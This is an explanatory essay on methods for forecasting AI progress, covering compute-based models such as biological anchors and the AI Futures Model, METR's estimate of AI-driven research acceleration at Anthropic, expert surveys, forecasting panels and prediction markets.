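A trend line holds only as long as whatever produced it continues. Some forecasters therefore model the causes of progress: money, chips, researchers and, increasingly, AI's own work on AI research. Such a model can forecast a change of pace that past scores don't show. It also requires many more assumptions, and a single bad one can make the forecast wrong.

### Biological anchors

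Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors was the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and when a company would be able to afford it. Nobody knew the amount, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and averaged them, giving the more plausible ones more weight. One guess was based on the computing capacity of a human brain, and another on the total computation in animal brains throughout evolution.

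Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra projected how much of it a company could afford, based on how much the company would spend, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how fast algorithms would improve. She extended the projection until it reached the weighted average of her estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI, which put the median date in the 2050s.

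In 2025 John Crox checked these growth rates, and the similar ones in a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, against Epoch AI's data:

| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were close. The compute figure was low partly because the model left out the trend toward longer training runs. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year, while Cotra assumed 30%.

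The required increase was about a trillionfold (twelve orders of magnitude). That takes about 22 years at the assumed growth rate of 3.6 times a year, and 12 years at the measured rate of 10.7 times. Correcting only the compute figure gives 18 years, while correcting only the algorithmic progress figure gives 13, so the algorithmic progress figure accounts for most of the error. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version, the date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

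Cotra took the algorithmic figure mainly from one paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months, a 68% improvement a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities that human-level AI would need. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task, and later research found that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple gains, than on hard ones.

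Cotra had written that this rate was the part of the model with the least research behind it. But the model treated the rate as a fixed number, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out at the time, which made it overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. If Cotra had entered a range from 30% to 200%, the model would have given those dates a higher probability.

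### When AI supplies the research effort

Cotra's original model had no term for AI speeding up its own development. Adding one takes an equation for how research turns into better software. The research group Forethought uses a standard one from the economics of growth in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In slightly simplified notation,

$$g = k\,L^{a}\,C^{b}\,S^{-d}$$

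Here $S$ is software efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and $g$ is its growth rate. $L$ is research labour, $C$ is the computing power available for experiments, and $k$ is a constant. The exponents $a$ and $b$ describe how much extra labour and compute help. The exponent $d$ describes diminishing returns, or how much harder further improvements become to find as software improves.

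While people do all the research, companies can keep $g$ steady by hiring more staff and buying more chips. Suppose AI then takes over the research, so that better software directly means more research labour and $L$ is proportional to $S$. The equation becomes

$$g = k'\,C^{b}\,S^{a-d}$$

With $C$ fixed, each doubling of efficiency adds research labour but also makes the next doubling harder. Growth speeds up if the first effect is larger ($a > d$) and slows down if the second is larger ($a < d$). Forethought writes the condition for speeding up as $r > 1$, where $r = a/d$. It estimates that $r$ is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

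The size of the acceleration also depends on $a$. Forethought's scenario replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. It expects this to speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Turning 900 into 8 implies an $a$ of about 0.3, and each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{d-a}$ times as long as the one before:

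| $r$ | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer |
| 0.8 | 5% longer |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter |

At the median value, software that had become a thousand times as efficient would be improving only 1.4 times as fast as at the start, so most of the "explosion" in a typical run would come from the initial eightfold jump. Whether $r$ is just above or just below 1 matters less over the first few doublings than one might expect from the word "explosion". Forethought gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would, but says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

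Scarce compute limits the jump, because 900 times as much labour has to share the same chips for experiments. This equation still lets a company make up for missing compute with enough extra labour, but under a harsher assumption no amount of labour is enough. If each experiment takes a researcher one day to design and then a cluster of chips one day to run, AI that cuts the design time to nothing makes research at most twice as fast, however many AI researchers there are. It is hard to tell from past data which assumption is right, because labour and compute grew together.

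### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model is the most detailed attempt to turn this loop into dates. Its inputs are projections of a leading company's computing power and human staff. From those it calculates, over and over:

1. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do.
2. Human coders and AI agents together, with the computing power for experiments, determine how many experiments the company can run.
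3. Research taste determines how much each experiment is worth. The model assumes that the very best researchers get almost four times as much from an experiment as typical ones, and that AI gradually climbs through this range.
4. The resulting research effort improves software efficiency, with diminishing returns, and so raises effective compute.

The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. This can't be observed directly, so the model ties it to a measurable quantity, called an anchor. The first anchor was METR's time horizon. Using it meant choosing the horizon an Automated Coder would need, then estimating how fast horizons grow with effective compute. Both choices proved contentious.

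Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other anchors in August. The one they prefer is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is now $U$, the excess over 1 doubles every $D$ months and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of $U^*$, the wait is

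$$T = D \times \log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The target is fairly forgiving, since raising it to the 32 that the full model gives would add under four months. The current uplift is another matter:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
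|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the bottom of a range that METR measured in a study, as roughly a lower bound. METR thought the study understated the benefit because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The figure of 4 was the average in an April survey of Anthropic's staff. The 3.5-month figure also comes from Anthropic's surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model.

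In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) considered an earlier survey of this kind weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, Anthropic's framing may have affected the answers, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. A constant exaggeration would have a limited effect, since the method relies mainly on the growth rate. But if staff have become more enthusiastic over time, the growth rate is wrong too.

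The third anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The target is a guess at how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Accounting disputes of the kind that moved OpenAI's figure by 40% make a difference of only about two points on the index, or less than two months of progress at 15 points a year. The target revenue is much less certain than the revenue figures.

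All three anchors gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the settings for each anchor. They say they tried not to look at the results before choosing the settings, but may have leaned subconsciously toward their existing views.

After adjusting the model's output by judgement, they published these dates for the Automated Coder, on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible:

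| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who built the model together and share the same evidence still differ by 40 years on the late end of their forecasts, so the model helps organise their disagreement more than it helps settle it.

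### Which revisions came from data

The group's dates moved later in December 2025 and earlier three times in 2026, for quite different reasons.

The December change was mostly remodelling. The group's earlier model, published in 2025 with its scenario *AI 2027*, gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. With Lifland's settings, the new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five years among these causes:

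| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before the milestone | about 2 years |
| New settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons | about 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power, not only labour | about 1 year |

Only 0.6 of the five years came from measuring slower growth in 80% horizons than expected. The rest came from changes in structure and other estimates. Part of the two years in the first row came from a bug, and another part came from the authors' unnoticed assumption that if AI permanently doubled research output, software would improve twice as fast forever.

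In the feedback equation, a one-off doubling of labour speeds up software progress only temporarily. The remaining problems get harder as software improves, and growth falls back to its old rate. With $r = 1.2$, the doubling eventually makes software about 2.3 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Progress stays faster only if the help from AI keeps increasing.

Three months later, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their median forecasts for the Automated Coder back toward the present, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time, much of the change came from new data. METR had released its revised task collection and results for new models, and both forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one, a judgement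 call that would bring the date forward by about six months at a constant four-month doubling time.

The August revision replaced much of the model but barely changed its conclusions. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier, to November 2027, and Lifland's to January 2030. The authors believed they understood the subject better and said they felt somewhat more confident, but they had to revise again within three months.

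### titotal's objection

The pseudonymous physicist titotal criticised the 2025 model in summer 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal mainly objected to the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Under this assumption, for a given first doubling time, the horizon becomes infinite after the same number of months whether it starts at one hour or one second. The assumption therefore largely determines the date before any measurement of AI is used, and titotal found little evidence for it in the data or in theory.

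This is a strong objection, and the group's own tests support it. When Kokotajlo switched the December model to a constant doubling time and left the other settings alone, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. METR's data can neither confirm nor rule out the assumption behind this five-year difference.

Kokotajlo replied that faster growth still makes more sense in theory, and that the objection matters less if horizons keep doubling about every four months. At that rate, even a constant doubling time gave 2030. The uplift anchor answers the objection better, because it has a finite target and depends much less on the shape of the curve. Lifland also never fully trusted the 2025 model. Its median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, while Lifland's own was 2030, to allow for undiscovered mistakes. In August 2026, Lifland thought 2030 still looked like the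 better estimate.

None of this shows that the forecast was too early. A badly supported assumption can still be true, and the group's next large surprise was that progress went faster than its model had predicted.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate of how fast the feedback loop was already running at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

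The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Its unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain. The fact that they were unreleased may be why public measures such as METR's own time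 horizons showed no clear speed-up during 2026.

METR then guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably helped in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. The evidence for the 80% figure is the most heavily redacted. Readers can examine the benchmark scores behind the doubling, but they have to trust METR on how much of the doubling comes from AI.

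METR is fairly but not fully independent. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it used free access to the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

Anthropic's private numbers were close to METR's. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. This support is only partly independent because both estimates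 draw on Anthropic's data.

### Why a doubled pace implies a much larger uplift

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works through the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment.

Progress comes from more training compute and better software. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2. Better software requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour (the exponent $a$ is one half), so tripling it takes $3^2 = 9$ times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra puts the required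 uplift at 4 to 9 times. That requirement rises as the easy improvements run out, so Cotra's guess for today is about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weak evidence, given METR's doubts about such surveys. Another METR researcher, Kwa (2026), started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the code is as good and concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

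The result depends heavily on the exponent. With the value of 0.3 implied by Forethought's scenario, tripling the pace of software progress would take about 39 times the labour, well beyond what even Anthropic's staff report. Part of the difference is that Forethought's scenario includes many more researchers working in parallel, who get in each other's way, while Cotra has in mind the same researchers working ten times as fast. But if the exponent really is as low as 0.3, METR has probably overestimated either the acceleration or AI's share of it.

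### How the forecasters responded

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the report implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Roughly, a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected a smaller speed-up, only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

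When a forecast misses by this much after only three months, the main error is usually in its estimate of conditions at the time it was made. In August, Kokotajlo put the current coding uplift at 2, while Cotra's reasoning in November implied about 10 for research labour as a whole. Uplift could not plausibly have grown that much in between, so either the August estimate was far too low or the November one is too high.

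The low end of METR's range would be largely unsurprising. If progress is 1.3 times its normal pace and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.15, which is the bottom of Greenblatt's range. At the high end, if progress is 3 times its normal pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the factor is 2.6.

The authors had not found a convincing explanation for the miss, so they did not replace the model. They tried two other approaches. First, they extended several simpler trends toward the Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone for fully automated AI research:

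| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Second, they kept the old model but discarded every simulation without a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The remaining runs had a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave later dates, because the runs that fit both figures were growing more slowly.

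Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but it works best when the model is broadly right and only its settings are wrong. Here the filter keeps fewer than one run in 25, even with Kokotajlo's settings. If the model missed the speed-up because of a flaw in its structure, the remaining runs match November by accident and may be badly wrong about February.

The simpler methods agree more closely, but several rely on one company's reports about itself. Some also ignore further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late if the rest of the reasoning is right.

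All the authors now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This revision, unlike the December one, came mainly from outside evidence, and the most important part of that evidence is a guess whose basis is not public.

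### A second company's figures

OpenAI has published a more direct measure of automation. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that, of the research tasks given to OpenAI's agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The October rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

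The rise from 23% to 46% fits METR's latest trend surprisingly well. It multiplies the odds of success by 2.9. In METR's data for GPT-5, each doubling of task length divided the odds by about 1.8. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, its agents' time horizon doubled about 1.8 times in seven months, or once every 3.9 months, compared with METR's estimate of 3.6 months.

The figures suggest a smaller uplift than Cotra's. If agents took over 46% of all research work and people did the rest at their usual speed, research labour would be 1.85 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require agents to take over 90%. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI is a different company and a failed attempt can still save a person time. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so the rise understates the improvement if those tasks are harder than in March, and overstates it if researchers have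 learned to avoid hopeless ones.

### The case for 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher long sceptical of a rapid take-off, accepts that AI is advancing quickly but still expects full automation much later. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, three weeks after METR's report, Erdil gave a median of 2040. But he also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert.

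Forethought expects a software explosion to last for several orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, but notes that Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that it would last for more than one. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so an explosion that ended after one order of magnitude would add about one year's worth of progress, and one that lasted for six would add about six years' worth.

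The best argument for Erdil's view is that experiments limit how fast AI progresses. AI can write code and propose ideas thousands of times faster than people, but the speed of a training run depends on the chips. Companies have already bought as many chips as they can, and if labour and compute are poor substitutes, each further increase in labour achieves less. Automating the whole economy also takes much more than automating AI research, which has unusually many tasks that a computer can check.

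Those who expect an explosion can answer that software progress at Anthropic has sped up without faster growth in training compute. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Better researchers can also get more from each experiment, for example by testing an idea on a small model first.

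Anthropic's speed-up does not yet contradict Erdil. Even if AI had raised the pace 1.7-fold for the whole year to October 2026, it would have added 0.7 of a year's progress, or less than one order of magnitude of effective compute. If the pace holds, the total added should pass one order of magnitude in 2027 or early 2028. That would be only moderate evidence against Erdil and Barnett's limit, because their argument concerns what software can do without more chips, and Anthropic keeps adding chips.

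## Surveys, panels, markets and AI forecasters

Every model of AI progress depends partly on judgement, for example about how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Forecasters can also collect judgement directly by asking many people for dates or probabilities and combining the answers. This reduces the effect of one person being badly wrong, but it doesn't help if everyone is wrong in the same direction.

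### Asking for dates and combining the answers

Researchers can ask about timing by fixing the probability and asking for a year ("By what year is there a 50% chance?"), or by fixing the year and asking for a probability ("How likely is it by 2045?"). Someone with a settled view should give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

Most people give only a few points on that curve, so the researchers have to fill in the rest. In their survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to three points from each person. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the combining involve judgement calls.

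The choice of average matters most when people disagree strongly. Suppose five people put the chance of a milestone by 2030 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 80%. The median is 10% and the mean is 23%. The median keeps one careless answer from distorting the result, but it hides that one of the five thinks the milestone is likely and may have information the others lack.

A combined date can also jump when few people change their minds. Suppose 45 of 100 respondents are sure that a milestone will come by 2035, and the other 55 are sure it won't come before 2080. The average probability stays at 45% from 2035 until 2080. If six people move from the later group to the earlier one, the 50% date becomes at least 45 years earlier.

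### Paying for accuracy

A flat fee gives respondents no financial reason to think hard. Organisers can instead pay according to a measure such as the Brier score, which rewards people for stating what they believe. A single prize for first place works less well. Among 1,000 entrants, someone who gives honest probabilities will rarely come first, because a few entrants who push every forecast toward 0% or 100% will get lucky.

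Prediction markets let traders profit from accurate forecasts. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. A trader who believes the true chance is 70% can buy at 60 cents and expect a profit of 10 cents, and this buying pushes the price up.

If the question settles next month, that profit is a 17% return in a month. If it settles in ten years, the same profit is about 1.6% a year on a bet with a 30% chance of losing the whole stake, so few traders will bother to correct the price.

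The price of a ten-year contract can also be too low to reflect the odds, even when traders agree on them. If safe investments return 4% a year, a dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so a contract that pays a dollar if an event with a 70% chance happens is worth about 47 cents. Platforms can fix this by paying interest on the money at stake, but the reward for correcting a mistake stays small. Contracts on human-level AI have a further problem, because its arrival could change what a dollar is worth to the winner.

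Scored tournaments have a similar problem with ten-year questions, because winners must wait a decade for their money and the organisers must still be operating then to pay it.

Markets are more useful for events a few weeks or months away. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* says that bettors' interests and readers' needs match best in markets that track near-term risks, such as a bank failure by the end of the month. It counts 2,821 such markets on the two largest platforms, with $3.8 billion in trades. Even these markets can overreact to news. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026, one market put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a pandemic that year at 19%, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026). The probability later fell to 5%.

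### The survey of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues' survey is the best-known source of forecast dates for human-level AI. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues took part, about 15% of those invited. AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, paid respondents for taking part but not for accuracy. It asked some respondents about machines that could do every task (high-level machine intelligence) and others about machines that could do every occupation (full automation of labour).

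| Target | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do the tasks that make up every job. The two dates should therefore be close, but they are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of researchers is unlikely to explain the gap.

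Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to give dates for the automation of four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. In the preprint, they add that some respondents may have pictured employers adopting the machines, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility.

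Forecasts also differed greatly depending on whether researchers were asked for years or for probabilities. Those who gave a year for each fixed probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each fixed year put it 34 years away. Sarma and colleagues say such framing effects shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years, but here the gap was 17. The published date of 2047 combines both groups, and nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate.

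These gaps suggest that many respondents had no date in mind beforehand and worked one out from whatever the question made them think of. The 2047 date is therefore weak evidence even about the decade. AI Impacts also advises readers, in the *FAQ* on its methods, to treat the answers as rough estimates.

The change between surveys is better evidence than the dates themselves, because the wording stayed the same. The date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving only one year in the previous six. But the 13-year shift overstates how much opinion changed. Linear interpolation between the 10% and 50% dates in the 2022 survey gives a probability of about 33% by 2047, so the probability for that year rose by roughly 17 percentage points. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average.

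AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as coming soon. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The 2023 answers predate reasoning models and METR's time horizons.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to track opinion more often. The panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. They answer a new set of questions roughly every month and explain their reasoning in writing. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

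Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics. Most of those on the panel earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a tournament funded by US intelligence. The rest earned it by being highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Research from 2015 found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, so luck does not explain their results.

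The fourth round, in November and December 2025, concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for several indirect signs of it:

- *Hard programming problems.* The median expert expected the best score on one test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.
- *Value per employee.* The median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, about 40% more than in late 2025.
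- *Tiny companies.* The median expert gave a 50% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2032.

These answers suggest that the median expert did not expect AI to replace most of the staff at AI companies by 2030. The programming forecast was out of date soon after the survey closed, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level expected for 2030. The test had only 15 problems, though, so the miss is smaller than it looks. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous leaders had solved one each and three different problems in total.

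### A vote share reported as a probability

Long-range forecasts are hard to score partly because people may never agree on what happened. No official statistic will settle whether AI progress to 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid, so LEAP asked its panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030. Their forecasts can then be scored against the panel's vote that year.

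The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" progress, but the first version of the panel's report misstated this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, who had criticised the question in a forum post, caught the mistake, and titotal set out why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 20% to choose it anyway. The expected vote share is

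$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%$$

so an expert who understands the question should answer 36%, even though their probability of rapid progress is 23%. With LEAP's scoring, which uses squared error, 36% is also the answer with the best expected score. If LEAP had used absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%.

The question took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. The Institute corrected the three passages describing the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". But nobody can tell how many people misread the question. titotal accepts the case for questions that researchers can score, but recommends also asking people directly how likely they think rapid progress is.

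Wording can matter far more than this. In an earlier survey by the Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 750,000 times smaller when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events (Bouchard, 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*).

### The panel's dates for human-level AI

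In spring 2026 LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

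The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century, so quoting it alone leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. An overall probability of 50% corresponds to $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$ on the conditional curve, which is about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the experts' unconditional median is in the late 2050s. Similarly, the 25% chance by 2039 becomes $0.8 \times 25\% = 20\%$, and the chance of AGI within ten years is below that.

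| Respondents | Asked in | Target | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Oct 2023 | Every task, including physical ones | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Respondents to the AI Futures Project's survey | 2025 | Every cognitive task | 2030 |

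LEAP's experts gave a later date than the AI researchers did in 2023, even though their target was easier and they had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. This may be partly because the panel's majority might recognise AGI only years after it arrives. The different mix of people probably matters too. The last row, from AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, shows how much selection can matter. People who volunteer for that survey probably follow AI closely, which could make them better informed or could mean they already expected AI to advance quickly.

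The LEAP panel's views have changed slowly. LEAP asked the same people in 2025 and 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. In nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both rounds took place before METR's report on Anthropic, so they don't show how the panel would respond to it.

### Conditional forecasts

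A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens first, so unlike a date alone, it shows what evidence would change a forecaster's mind. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions to governments, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening is of little use to an official who wants to know whether a policy would change that chance.

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a small trial of the method, described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018. They then estimated it again, assuming that by 2027 AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended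 projects.

| Group | Chance of threefold acceleration | If AI beats researchers on month-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

When asked to imagine this result, superforecasters more than doubled their estimate, while experts hardly changed theirs. METR concluded that seeing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

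The numbers also have to fit together. If $A$ is the acceleration and $E$ is the result on month-long projects, then

$$P(A) = P(E)\,P(A \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(A \mid \text{not } E)$$

If the superforecasters were one person who gave $E$ a 25% chance, their 8% and 18% estimates would be consistent only if they would lower their estimate to about 5% when the result fails to appear. The experts' estimates are consistent only if they consider the result either almost certain or almost irrelevant. These are medians from 18 people, so a few different answers could change these conclusions, and METR calls the findings only suggestive.

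The two groups disagreed much more about what rapid progress would do to society. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. This gap did not close even when the forecasters assumed a tenfold acceleration. Better measurements of AI research would therefore resolve little of the disagreement, because the superforecasters doubted that faster AI progress would overcome physical limits and human intervention.

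### A million settled questions

Crowds do well on ordinary forecasting questions. *The knowability of the future*, a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, covers about a million settled contracts and questions on four platforms, across 12 subject areas and lasting from hours to years. Events happened about as often as the crowd's probabilities implied, even early on, when little information was available.

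Forecasts can be well calibrated overall because their errors cancel out. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Blizovsky's *Study from Tel Aviv University* (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that crowds overestimated the chance of events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections.

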